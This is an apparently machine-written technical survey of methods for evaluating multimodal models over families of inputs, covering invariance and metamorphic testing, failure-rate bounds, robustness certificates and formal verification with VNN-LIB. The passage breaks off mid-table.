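# Evaluating multimodal models over families of inputs: invariance tests, certified robustness and formal verification

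## From single test examples to families of inputs

Multimodal models are machine-learning systems that take more than one kind of input. Some answer questions about photographs. Others find cars and cyclists in combined camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), or move a robot arm according to a camera view and a written instruction. Evaluators usually test such a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of examples with known answers, and report the share of correct outputs. Methods from software testing, statistics and formal verification instead aim to support a single claim about an input family, which is a defined set or distribution of inputs. An input family might contain every small change to one photograph, every rewording of one question, or every traffic scene that a simulator can generate. A specification consists of an input family and the property that the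 model's outputs must have on it.

### What a benchmark score leaves open

A benchmark score estimates how often a model is right on the inputs of interest, provided that the test examples represent those inputs and that the model did not train on the examples. The second condition can easily fail. In *Camera and LiDAR BEV Fusion for Cooperative 3D Object Detection*, Shahbaz and Agarwal (2026) describe their detector for a roadside-perception challenge and report that 44 of the 50 test frames also appeared, with their labels, in the released training and validation data.

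Even a clean score counts each example only once, so it provides little information about very similar inputs. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model (one that takes images and text), whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies. The model answered yes, but when they shifted the picture two pixels to the left, it answered no. Across a whole benchmark, with 27 alterations per image, about 7% of the altered copies changed the model's answer, but 36% of the images had at least one copy that did. Some of these alterations are more disruptive than a small shift, such as 30-degree rotations and misleading text printed over the picture. With horizontal shifts alone, 6% of the copies changed the answer, and 17% of the images had at least one copy that did.

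A model's average accuracy over variants can be much higher than the share of questions it answers correctly in every variant. Suppose that each question in a large test has ten variants, and that the model answers 95% of all variants correctly. If the errors all fall on the same 5% of questions, the model gets all ten variants right on the other 95%. If no question has more than one error, it gets all ten right on only 50%. If errors are independent, with a 5% chance on each variant, the expected share is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In general, with m variants per question and average accuracy a, the share of questions with every variant correct is at most a and at least 1 − m(1 − a), or zero if that is negative. At 95% accuracy, the lower bound reaches zero with twenty variants.

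Models' errors cluster on particular problems, to a degree that varies between models. *Sci-Rho* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) writes 606 science problems as small programs that redraw the figure and change the numbers, and generates ten versions of each. In physics, GPT-5.4 averaged 94.6% and got all ten versions right for 84.6% of the problems. If its errors had been independent, the second figure would have been about 57%. Roughly 105 wrong answers fell on just 30 of the 195 physics problems, which the model handles unreliably. Two Qwen3.5 models had almost the same physics average, 87.0% and 86.7%, but got all ten versions right for 56.4% and 49.2% of the problems.

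*DynaMath* (2024) applied this measure to 501 mathematics programs. For every model it covered, the share of programs with all ten variants answered correctly was at most about half the model's average accuracy. It also asked the models identical questions repeatedly, because a model that picks its words partly at random can fail one variant in ten by chance.

In both of these tests, the correct answer changes with the numbers. Invariance is the narrower requirement that the output stay the same, or equivalent, under changes that should not matter. Here too, requiring consistency across all variants gives a lower figure than averaging over them. For eight phrasings of a question about an object's colour, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports that answers agreed with those to the baseline phrasing 93.9% of the time on average, while all eight agreed in 81.7% of cases.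 On text-only benchmarks, *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single kind of meaning-preserving edit also changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases.

### Four kinds of claim

Testing ten variants checks only ten members of the family S. To describe failures across the whole family, we use f for the model and fail(x) for the event that the output f(x) lacks the required property. Our running example is a model that must report whether a camera image shows a pedestrian.

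The cheapest claim is the result of a search. An evaluator looks through S for a failure and reports whether one turned up:

found x in S with fail(x), or: tried x₁, …, xₙ in S and none failed.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, call this task falsification. One missed pedestrian refutes the statement that the model never fails on S and gives developers a case to study, but it does not show how common such cases are. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence, because it may mean either that the model never fails on S or that the search was poor. Corso and colleagues point out that a tester who sees only inputs and outputs might need a prohibitive or even infinite number of samples to prove that no failure exists.

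A failure-rate bound puts a number on the matter. The evaluator fixes a distribution D over the family, such as a simulator's random street scenes, and claims:

Pr[fail(x)] ≤ p for x drawn from D, with confidence 1 − α.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for language and vision-language models. The evaluator draws independent inputs from the distribution D, counts the acceptable outputs, and computes a confidence interval for the true probability of an acceptable output. If 300 independent scenes produce no failure, the evaluator can put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, because at a true rate of 1% or more, 300 scenes without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). An organisation can compare this bound with the failure rate it is willing to accept. A 1% bound still allows up to 10,000 failures per million scenes on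 average, and it holds only for inputs drawn from D, so a bound computed from daytime scenes does not apply to night scenes or to scenes chosen by an attacker.

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a specification holds, and it leaves the attacker no such opening. In its probabilistic form it usually concerns one input x₀ and a radius r:

for every x within distance r of x₀, not fail(x); the procedure issues a false certificate with probability at most α.

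Unlike a failure-rate bound, the certificate covers every image within the radius. The only uncertainty is whether the random samples used to compute it were misleading. In *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) define probabilistic verification as a procedure that, when a failure exists within the radius, returns "not verified" with probability at least 1 − α. An evaluator may conclude that no change within r, including one that nobody has yet invented, makes the model miss this pedestrian. Each photograph needs its own certificate, and α applies to each one, so a thousand certificates at α = 0.001 could include about one false one. In the most scalable method, the guarantee applies to a version of the model that votes over noisy copies of the image, rather than to the original model.

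An outright proof removes α:

for every x in S, not fail(x).

Li and colleagues call this deterministic verification and distinguish complete from incomplete verifiers. A complete verifier returns "not verified" only when a failure exists, whereas an incomplete one may also do so because its method is too coarse to prove a true statement. Complete verification is NP-complete, so in practice the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Chaudhary and colleagues add that deterministic verification loses precision on modern language models and needs access to parameters that vendors keep private. They conclude that statistical bounds are the strongest guarantee attainable in real deployments. That seems right for whole models at current scale, but not for small networks, as Corso and colleagues note.

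Searches and certificates work well together because a search alone can overestimate a model's robustness, while certificates alone can underestimate it. Suppose that an attack finds a failure near 30 of 100 test images, and a verifier certifies 55 of the others at the same radius. Then between 55% and 70% of the images are robust, apart from the small chance of a false certificate, and 15 images remain undecided.

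### The parts of a multimodal model

A multimodal model's design affects what its failures look like and which methods apply. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes the common design in three steps. An encoder turns each input Xᵢ into numbers, Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ). Fusion combines them into one representation, Z = fuse(Z₁, …, Zₙ). A decoder or output layer then produces Y = g(Z). For images, the encoder is often a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and computes a vector for each. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own vector.

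CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard embedding-comparison model and has almost no fusion. One encoder maps the image to a vector (its embedding), another maps a caption to a vector in the same space, and the model measures how similar the two are. To classify a picture, the user writes candidate captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and takes the one closest to the image. The output is a label, which is convenient for certification, but the user chooses the labels, and each new set of captions makes a new classifier. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) argues that certificates for such models must therefore be quick to compute.

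Text-generating models such as LLaVA feed the image vectors to a language model. In Qwen3.5, according to *Qwen-VLA* (2026), image tokens are placed among the text tokens and a single transformer processes both. The decoder computes probabilities for the next token, picks a token, appends it and repeats. If it picks tokens by random sampling, the same input can produce different sentences on different runs. Rosenfeld and colleagues switched random sampling off for most of their tests.

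Shahbaz and Agarwal's camera-lidar detector fuses images from three roadside cameras with a cloud of lidar points in a shared map of the scene from above (a bird's-eye view), then predicts a three-dimensional box around each object. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) reports that existing detectors that fuse sensor data in a shared view perform much worse when data from either sensor are missing, corrupted or noisy.

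Models that output robot actions put an action module after a vision-language model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examines two such systems. In one of them, π0.5, a 300-million-parameter action module turns random noise into a movement in several steps. The module receives the scene and the instruction only through the vision-language model's embeddings, so a misreading there directly affects the movement. Other robots accept a short list of commands, and each command can serve as a class label. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a service robot with commands such as base-forward and gripper-open.

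### Distance and adversarial examples

Defining "every small change to an image" requires a way to measure the size of a change. We can treat an image as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1. The ℓ2 distance between two images is then the straight-line distance, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², and the ℓ0 distance is the number of positions at which they differ. Changing 100 values by 0.01 each gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 and an ℓ0 distance of 100. Changing one value by 0.1 gives the same ℓ2 distance but an ℓ0 distance of 1.

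Of the two distances, ℓ0 is the natural one for text. The ℓ0 distance between "What color is the car?" and "What color is this car?" is 1, if each word is one token. "Can you tell me the color of the car?" has a different length, so a position-by-position count no longer works. Jain and colleagues give each input type its own perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to that input. For example, a specification might allow an ℓ2 distance of up to 0.5 for the image and up to two replaced tokens for the question.

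An adversarial example is an input within the budget of a given input on which the model gives a wrong answer. For example, if a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a stop sign but labels a visually identical copy at ℓ2 distance 0.3 as a speed-limit sign, the copy is an adversarial example. Similarly, if replacing "film" with "movie" in a film review (ℓ0 distance 1) flips the predicted sentiment from positive to negative, the edited review is an adversarial example. Such inputs count as adversarial examples whether or not an attacker has looked for them.

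These distances do not always match what people see. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Shifting a checkerboard of single black and white pixels sideways by one pixel, with the last column wrapping round to the front, changes every value by 1 and gives an ℓ2 distance of about 388, the largest possible. Photographs are smoother, so a shift usually changes their values less. But the two-pixel shift that changed the butterfly answer would still normally lie far outside an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and a certificate at that radius would not cover it.

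### Discrete tokens and outputs without labels

Researchers developed most certification methods for image classifiers, and multimodal systems differ from these in both their inputs and their outputs. Pixel values vary almost continuously, so one can add a little noise to a pixel, follow a gradient through it or bound its effect over an interval. Tokens are discrete, and no token lies halfway between "left" and "right". One can add noise to the token vectors, but the result seldom corresponds to a sentence that a user could type. Seferis and colleagues add noise only to the image and leave changes to characters and words for future work.

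The set of possible edits is finite but can still be too large to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a twenty-token question has about 475 billion versions that differ from it in exactly two tokens. Most of them are nonsense, and some reverse the meaning, so limiting the number of changed tokens is a poor way to limit the change in meaning.

Comparing outputs requires a rule for when two of them count as the same. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, but a text generator with the same vocabulary and a limit of twenty tokens has around 10⁹⁴ possible replies. If each reply were its own class, "yes" and "yes, there is" would count as different answers. Even numerical answers need a rule, such as the one used by Azmi and colleagues, who accept values within 1% of the correct one. Bounding boxes need an overlap threshold, and continuous robot motions need a tolerance.

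For free text, evaluators use a judge, which is a program or second model that sorts replies into acceptable and unacceptable, or into groups with the same meaning. Judges make mistakes, so the guarantee from Seferis and colleagues holds only if the judge's error rate stays within an assumed limit. A certificate for free text therefore applies to the model and its judge together.

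## Stating the input family and the required output

Every search, bound or proof starts from a written specification, so a mistake in the specification undermines the result. A model that answers correctly can violate the specification if the family S contains an input on which the correct answer has changed. A model can also satisfy the specification and still fail in use if S leaves out inputs that occur there. An evaluator therefore needs to know what a family covers, what it misses, and who or what establishes the correct answer for its members.

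### Choosing the input family

The most familiar family is a distance ball around one image x₀:

S = {x : ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε}.

The double bars can stand for the ℓ2 distance or for the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ball contains faint sensor noise and every attack that stays within ε, but few shifts, rotations or changes of lighting. Evaluators assume, without checking, that changes this small do not alter the correct answer, but they can when the object is small. Suppose a distant pedestrian covers 4 by 10 pixels and differs from the road behind by 0.04 in each of the three colour values. Painting the pedestrian out changes 120 values by 0.04, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.44. A ball of radius 0.5 then includes a picture of an empty road, and the specification requires the model to report a pedestrian there.

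For text, the closest equivalent is the set of questions with at most k replaced tokens. This set excludes longer and shorter rewordings, and a replacement can change the correct answer. Evaluators can limit the replacements to a list of synonyms, but they then rely on whoever compiled the list to choose words that preserve the answer. Even a listed synonym may not fit every context. For example, "movie" can replace "film" in a review, but not in "a film of oil".

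A parameterised transformation describes a family with one or two numbers, for example all rotations of an image by up to ten degrees:

S = {T_θ(x₀) : −10° ≤ θ ≤ 10°}.

Brightness works the same way, with an amount b added to every pixel. These families include changes far too large to fit in a small ball around the original image, but they exclude a rotated image with a little noise added. By choosing the range, the evaluator asserts that the correct answer stays the same throughout it. For example, a handwritten 6 is still a 6 when rotated ten degrees but becomes a 9 at 180 degrees.

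People or a language model usually write the paraphrases as a list. The list can include phrasings of any length and word order, but it leaves out any that its writers didn't think of. Human readers or a second model must confirm that the phrasings all mean the same thing. A short list is easier to verify than the other families because, if the model being tested picks its words without randomness, running it once on each phrasing settles the claim for the whole list.

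A scene generator is a program g that turns settings s, such as the weather and the positions of pedestrians, into a picture. The family is everything it can draw:

S = {g(s) : s in 𝒮}, where 𝒮 is the set of allowed settings.

The generator's settings record where the pedestrians are, so each picture comes with its correct answer. In Lumos, the specification language of Chaudhary and colleagues, the evaluator describes such scenes as graphs of objects and relations. The recorded answer can be wrong when a pedestrian is completely hidden behind a lorry, so the evaluator also needs a rule about visibility. The family includes only scenes the generator can draw.

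Finally, an evaluator can define an input family as the straight line between two of a model's internal vectors, such as the embeddings of the same street by day and by night. This line can represent a gradual change of meaning, but a point halfway along it may not correspond to any actual picture, in which case a human checker would have no image to inspect.

### Writing the required output as a formula

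For a classifier, the simplest property is that the label stays the same:

label(f(x)) = label(f(x₀)) for every x in S.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) define adversarial robustness this way in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. A model satisfies the formula even if it mistakes the pedestrian in x₀ for a lamp post, as long as it makes the same mistake everywhere in the ball. Evaluators who care about correctness replace the right-hand side with the true label y.

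A positive margin expresses the same requirement in numbers. If f_j(x) is the model's score for label j, the margin is the lead of the true label over its closest rival:

f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x) > 0.

This form suits verifiers because they can compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole family and check whether it is above zero. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) instead defines robustness as the scores moving by at most δ, or ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ. A model can meet either requirement without meeting the other. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 swap places when each moves by 0.02, but a winning score can drop from 0.99 to 0.70 without changing the label.

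Detectors return boxes, and evaluators compare a predicted box B with the correct box B* by their overlap, also known as intersection over union:

area(B ∩ B*) / area(B ∪ B*) ≥ τ.

If the correct box is 100 pixels wide and the predicted box is the same size but shifted 10 pixels sideways, the overlap is 90/110, or about 0.82. A threshold of τ = 0.5 allows a sideways error of 33 pixels for this box, but only 3 pixels for a distant pedestrian whose box is 10 pixels wide.

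For free text, the property refers to a judge J, which compares two answers:

J(f(x), f(x₀)) = "same meaning".

The last kind of property requires the output to change. Its weak form is f(x) ≠ f(x₀), which any different answer satisfies, including a wrong one. When the evaluator can work out the new correct answer y′, the stronger form f(x) = y′ is better.

### Invariance, equivariance and sensitivity

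Let T be a change to the input. The required response takes one of three forms:

- Invariance: f(T(x)) = f(x). A model that counts three cups on a table should still count three after the picture becomes slightly darker.
- Equivariance: f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the matching change to the output. When the instruction is "draw a box around the dog" and the picture moves 40 pixels to the right, the box should also move 40 pixels to the right.
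- Sensitivity: f(T(x)) ≠ f(x). If someone edits the dog out of the picture, the answer to "Is there a dog on the sofa?" should change from yes to no.

The required output in an equivariance test must account for the edges of the image. If the shift pushes half the dog out of the frame, the correct box is narrower than the shifted one.

A set of specifications should require sensitivity as well as invariance. Invariance tests alone cannot distinguish a good model from one that answers "yes" to every question, or from one that ignores the image and guesses from the wording, because those models are also invariant.

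### Is the left cup red?

A picture shows a red cup on the left and a blue cup on the right, and the question is "Is the left cup red?" The correct answer is yes. A hue shift rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel, where red is at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°.

| Change | Cup that the question refers to | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror flip | blue | no |
| Hue shift of 5° | red | yes |
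| Hue shift of 20° | between red and orange | undefined |
| Hue shift of 120° | green | no |
| New wording: "Is the cup on the left red?" | red | yes |
| Mirror flip and hue shift of 120° | red (formerly blue) | yes |
| Mirror flip, with "left" replaced by "right" | red | yes |

The mirror flip reverses the answer here only because the other cup is blue. If both cups were red, the answer would stay the same, and if the picture had only one cup, it would be unclear what "the left cup" referred to, both before and after the flip. An evaluator who flips a thousand pictures therefore needs to know the colours and positions of the cups in each one.

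Whether one question is a paraphrase of another can also depend on the picture. "Is the red cup on the left?" has the same answer as the original question in this scene. If there were two red cups, the answer to the original question would still be yes, but "the red cup" would no longer refer to a single cup.

At a hue shift of 20°, people would disagree about whether the cup is red, so requiring "yes" would penalise models for a reasonable reading of "red". The evaluator can limit the family to shifts of 5°, or accept both answers in the doubtful range.

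In the last two rows, two changes that each reverse the answer cancel out. The flip combined with the hue shift does so by luck, since a shift of 120° happens to turn blue into red. The flip combined with the change of wording works for any colours. If a(x, t) is the correct answer to question t about image x, then

a(flip(x), swap(t)) = a(x, t),

where swap exchanges "left" and "right". Geometry vouches for this rule, so the evaluator can apply it to unlabelled pictures. It does require some attention to language: in "Is the cup left on the table red?", the word "left" is not a direction.

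A joint specification covers every pairing of an allowed image with an allowed question. With 20 versions of the image and 10 of the question, originals included, there are 200 pairs. Varying one input at a time while keeping the other unchanged checks only 29 of them.

### Encoding a specification for a verifier

To prove such a property, a verifier needs both the model and the property in machine-readable form. The network usually comes as an ONNX file (Open Neural Network Exchange), which stores its operations and weights as a graph. The property comes in VNN-LIB, the standard query language of the field. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, verifiers typically handle properties with a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output:

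for every x, if P(x) then Q(f(x)).

The query itself describes the opposite, an input with P(x) true and Q(f(x)) false. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, spell out the convention for the field's annual competition: if no input satisfies the query, the property holds, and any input that does satisfy it is a counterexample. Take a toy network with two input values, a score Y[0] for "pedestrian" and a score Y[1] for "no pedestrian". The claim that it reports a pedestrian for all inputs within 0.02 of (0.50, 0.30) becomes:

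```
(declare-network detector
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.48) (<= X[0] 0.52)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.28) (<= X[1] 0.32)))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

The final line describes the failure. An evaluator who writes the desired outcome there instead will read the verifier's reply backwards.

These queries become long because each pixel needs its own bounds. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property for small images with ten possible labels that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would need 301,056 bounds. Cordeiro and colleagues also describe two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, in which the evaluator writes the property once and attaches it to a dataset.

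Words and other discrete inputs fit badly into this format. Suppose an input is 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". The exact condition is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each such alternative greatly increases the computation needed for verification, so users commonly write 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. A proof over this wider range still covers both actual values, but a counterexample at 0.97 doesn't correspond to any possible input.

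The first version of VNN-LIB was poorly suited to multimodal models because a query could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two networks, or two runs of the same network, users first had to merge the ONNX files, so the file they verified was not the one they deployed. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the first version had no formally defined syntax or semantics, and that different verifiers had adopted incompatible variants.

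Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard, announced in December 2025 (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), lets a query declare several inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a network that takes an image and ten metadata values and returns a box and scores for 1,000 classes. A query can also place conditions on values inside the network. It can declare two copies of one network as well, which lets an evaluator state an equivariance property for a whole range of images at once. For example, the query can say that the second input is the mirror image of the first and require the outputs to match accordingly. The verifier can reuse results about one copy when it analyzes the other.

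Version 2.0 also requires the evaluator to state the number type. Many verifiers calculate as if networks used exact real numbers. The type "real" explicitly permits this, but the resulting proof may be invalid because computers round. A verifier can comply with the standard and still reject some queries, such as those about two networks, because the standard lets tools report which features they support.

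### The problem of specifying perception

VNN-LIB works well when each input has its own meaning. In ACAS Xu, the field's oldest benchmark, a network for aircraft collision avoidance receives five measurements, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. One of its properties is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, a condition that intervals on the five measurements express exactly.

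"No pedestrian is missed" has the same logical form, with "x shows a pedestrian" as the precondition. But the input is now an array of pixel values, and nobody has a formula for which arrays show a pedestrian. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) observes that an error-free way of finding the pedestrians in an image would already solve the detection problem. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but points out that each of these is as hard to specify as the pedestrian.

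When no formula defines the correct output, human judgement is the usual substitute. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) takes agreement with human labels as the ideal for a classifier. But people cannot always determine the correct label either. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) discusses a labelling rule under which a person with a bicycle counts as a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground, and as a rider otherwise. In some images it is impossible to tell whether a foot is on the ground, so the correct label is in doubt.

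Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose to make the simulator part of the specification. Instead of quantifying over images, the evaluator quantifies over the simulator's settings:

for every s in 𝒮, Φ(s, f(g(s))).

The property Φ can refer to the pedestrians' positions because s contains them. In the running example, Φ could require that every visible pedestrian within 40 metres has a predicted box with an overlap of at least 0.5. The paper also suggests splitting the model into a perception part p and a reasoning part that chooses the action. The perception part must recover the settings to within a tolerance ε, so that ‖p(g(s)) − s‖ ≤ ε. A manufacturer could then verify the perception part once and re-verify only the reasoning part for each country's traffic rules.

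The proposal shifts the difficulty to the simulator, which must produce sufficiently realistic and varied pictures. A verifier also needs g as a formula, which Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave to future work. Their test case uses small black-and-white images in which white pixels are obstacles, and the model must raise an alert when one appears in the bottom half. As they acknowledge, this property can be written directly over the pixels, so the example does not test the idea on properties that can't be. Relying on a simulator is much less of a problem for sampling and failure-rate bounds, which only require running it.

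*Generate and Verify* (2020) replaces the simulator with a decoder, a neural network trained to turn scene settings into images. It joins the decoder to the perception network so that a verifier can treat the two as one network whose inputs are interpretable scene settings. A counterexample is then a scene setting that the decoder can turn into an image for inspection. The proof covers only the images the decoder produces, so the evaluator has to use data to check how closely they resemble real camera images.

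Xie and colleagues instead use a second network to define the concept. If g detects stop signs and f drives the car, the property becomes

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier can process this formula, but "stop sign" now means whatever g detects. When both networks fail to detect the same dirty sign, the precondition is false, so the case satisfies the specification. To make shared mistakes less likely, Xie and colleagues advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture. I think different training data is the minimum, because the proof cannot reveal errors that the two networks share.

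*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) reports that verification over all possible pixel values always produced counterexamples that experts rejected as unlike anything seen in practice, such as images without textures. Its remedy is to work near the end of the network. A small additional network is trained to recognise a condition on the input from the values in a late layer, and the verifier checks whether that condition can occur together with an undesired output.

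In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) also state properties over internal features, but use CLIP to define the concepts. One of their specifications is that whenever a classifier predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger in the image than "ears". They average CLIP's embeddings of several captions about wheels to get a direction, then measure the concept's strength by how closely the image's embedding aligns with it. A linear map with an offset, fitted on example images, translates the classifier's features into CLIP's space. Verification takes much less computation because it skips the large network that turns pixels into features. But if that network misses a pedestrian, the features contain no sign of one, so a rule about images with pedestrians does not apply and verification cannot detect the error.

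## Testing invariance with generated variants

An evaluator who has written a specification can generate members of the input family and look for violations. A program can produce thousands of variants of a photograph and a question, but nobody has labelled those variants with correct answers. Software testers developed metamorphic testing to solve the same problem for programs whose output is hard to check. A metamorphic relation is a rule about how the output should change, if at all, when the input changes in a known way. A tester can apply it without knowing the correct output. For example, someone testing a sine function may not know sin(1.3) to ten decimal places, but can check that the function returns the same value for 1.3 and π − 1.3.

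*Perception Matters* (Yuan, Wang et al., 2021) applied the method to visual question answering. Its framework, MetaVQA, generates questions about the objects in a picture, then negates the question or inserts an object and checks how this affects the answers. CheckList (2020), an earlier behavioural test suite for language models, takes a similar approach. It makes small targeted edits, some of which should leave the prediction unchanged while others should move it in a known direction. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) adapts CheckList's approach to images with captions.

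### From a relation to a score

The evaluator first chooses relations that hold for the task. Some require the model's answer to stay the same when the input changes (invariance), and others require it to change (sensitivity). A relation can also connect different kinds of input. Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same content as an image, as text and as a mixture of the two, and none answered consistently across the three.

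Generators range from fixed templates to neural networks. Lee wraps captions in phrases such as "a photo of", replaces words with synonyms, and reorders clauses. *MM-R3* (Chou, Chandhok and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-3.5 to write three rephrasings of each question. *VLTEST* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) encodes each picture as a 32-by-32 grid of codes from a fixed set of 8,192, replaces the most frequent codes with others, and decodes the grid back into pixels. This changes colours and textures throughout the picture.

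The evaluator then discards variants for which the relation does not hold. People can check a few hundred by hand. For larger numbers, Duan and colleagues use automatic filters. One filter keeps a reworded question only if a language model gives a probability of at least 0.80 that each version implies the other. Another keeps a changed picture only if its embedding stays close to the original's.

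A model's answers to the variants may change by chance. With commercial models, Duan and colleagues repeat the relevant calls five times and count an answer as wrong only if at least three of the repeats are wrong.

Two scores are common. Pairwise consistency is the share of pairs of variants whose answers agree. For K variants with answers y₁, …, y_K,

C = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} [yᵢ ≡ yⱼ],

where the bracket is 1 if the two answers mean the same and 0 otherwise. Worst-variant accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every variant. If cᵢₖ is 1 when the model answers variant k of question i correctly, and 0 otherwise, then over N questions

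W = (1/N) · Σᵢ min(cᵢ₁, …, cᵢ_K).

Suppose a model is asked whether there is a pedestrian in each of five versions of a street scene, and all five contain one. If it answers yes for four of them, six of the ten pairs of answers agree, so C is 60%. If it answers no for all five, C is 100%. In both cases, the question adds nothing to W.

For free-text answers, pairwise consistency also depends on how we decide that two answers mean the same thing. Chou and colleagues count two answers as consistent if their sentence embeddings have a similarity above 0.7. Contradictory answers such as "the dog is on the left" and "the dog is on the right" can easily pass that test.

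Finally, the evaluator reads the failures, because a count of failing inputs does not show how many separate defects a model has. In a sample of 180 failures from VLTest, 98 involved attaching a property to the wrong object or misjudging how objects relate in space.

### Paraphrases and contradictory captions

CLIP and similar models return a similarity score, so an evaluator can measure their response to a paraphrase even when no label changes. Let s(I, c) be the similarity between image I and its caption c. Lee compares it with the similarity for a paraphrase c′ and for a caption c† in which one detail is wrong:

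- invariance error = average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|
- sensitivity gap = average of s(I, c) − s(I, c†)
- positive rate = share of cases with s(I, c) > s(I, c†)

If the caption scores 0.30, a paraphrase 0.29 and a contradictory caption 0.25, the invariance error is 0.01, the gap is 0.05, and the case counts as positive. A model that ranks captions at random has a positive rate of 0.5.

The data are 40,000 photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, each with five captions written by people. A program makes each contradictory caption by replacing one object, colour or number word with another, such as "dog" with "cat". The test ran each of the nine models on about 1.2 million comparisons with paraphrases and 80,632 with contradictory captions. OpenCLIP and EVA02-CLIP are publicly available models related to CLIP, and SigLIP is a similar model trained with a different objective.

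| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.898 |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0.896 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.873 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.866 |
| SigLIP2 base, 224 pixels | 0.041 | 0.008 | 0.649 |
| SigLIP large, 384 pixels | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.538 |
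| SigLIP base, 224 pixels | 0.055 | −0.017 | 0.474 |
| SigLIP base, 384 pixels | 0.058 | −0.021 | 0.464 |

The first two columns depend on the spread of a model's similarity scores. Doubling every score would double both numbers without changing any ranking. The ratio of the gap to the error avoids this problem. It is about 6 for EVA02-CLIP, 5 for the larger OpenCLIP model, 3 for the smaller CLIP model and 0.15 for the large SigLIP model.

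Even the better models have trouble with counts. CLIP ViT-B/16 scores the true caption higher than the false one in 95.5% of cases when the false caption has the wrong object, 82.7% when it has the wrong colour and only 66.5% when it has the wrong count. Invariance error also depends on the type of paraphrase. For EVA02-CLIP, it rises from 0.004 with simple template wrappers to 0.009 with changes of syntax and vocabulary, so a test built only from templates would have made the model look more stable than it is.

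Lee attributes SigLIP's results to its training, which scores each image-caption pair separately instead of ranking captions against each other. But Lee also describes SigLIP as strong at zero-shot classification, which consists of ranking captions that name different objects. A model that ranks such captions at chance should do badly at that task. SigLIP2's positive rate is also odd, at 0.68 for medium-strength contradictions and 0.12 for the strongest ones, which should be the easiest to reject. Lee reports using each model's official preprocessing, but these figures would justify checking the test setup for faults before concluding that the models ignore the words.

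### Changing the image and the question together

Some failures appear only when the image and the question both change. In one example from Duan and colleagues, a model correctly answered that the doughnuts in an image were brown. It gave the same answer when only their shading changed slightly, and when only the question changed, from "What color are the donuts?" to "Which color do these donuts have?" With both changes, it answered yellow.

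Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRA*, test visual question answering with four metamorphic relations. The first combines a paraphrase with a mild change to the picture, such as a small rotation or brightness change. The others alter details of an object, alter the whole scene, or add text to the picture. A model counts as robust only if it gives the dataset's answer to the original and every variant, the criterion behind worst-variant accuracy. Xu and colleagues report that current models are fairly robust to changes to the whole picture but vulnerable to small local changes and changes in embedded text. They feed the original and its variants to the model in a single batch, which they compare to successive examples in a prompt. If the model has access to the earlier examples, it may repeat an earlier answer, so separate calls would be a stricter test.

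A wrong answer after a joint change might be due to only one of the two changes. VLTest therefore runs four versions of each example and reports a joint failure only when it finds this pattern:

| | Original question | Changed question |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | correct | correct |
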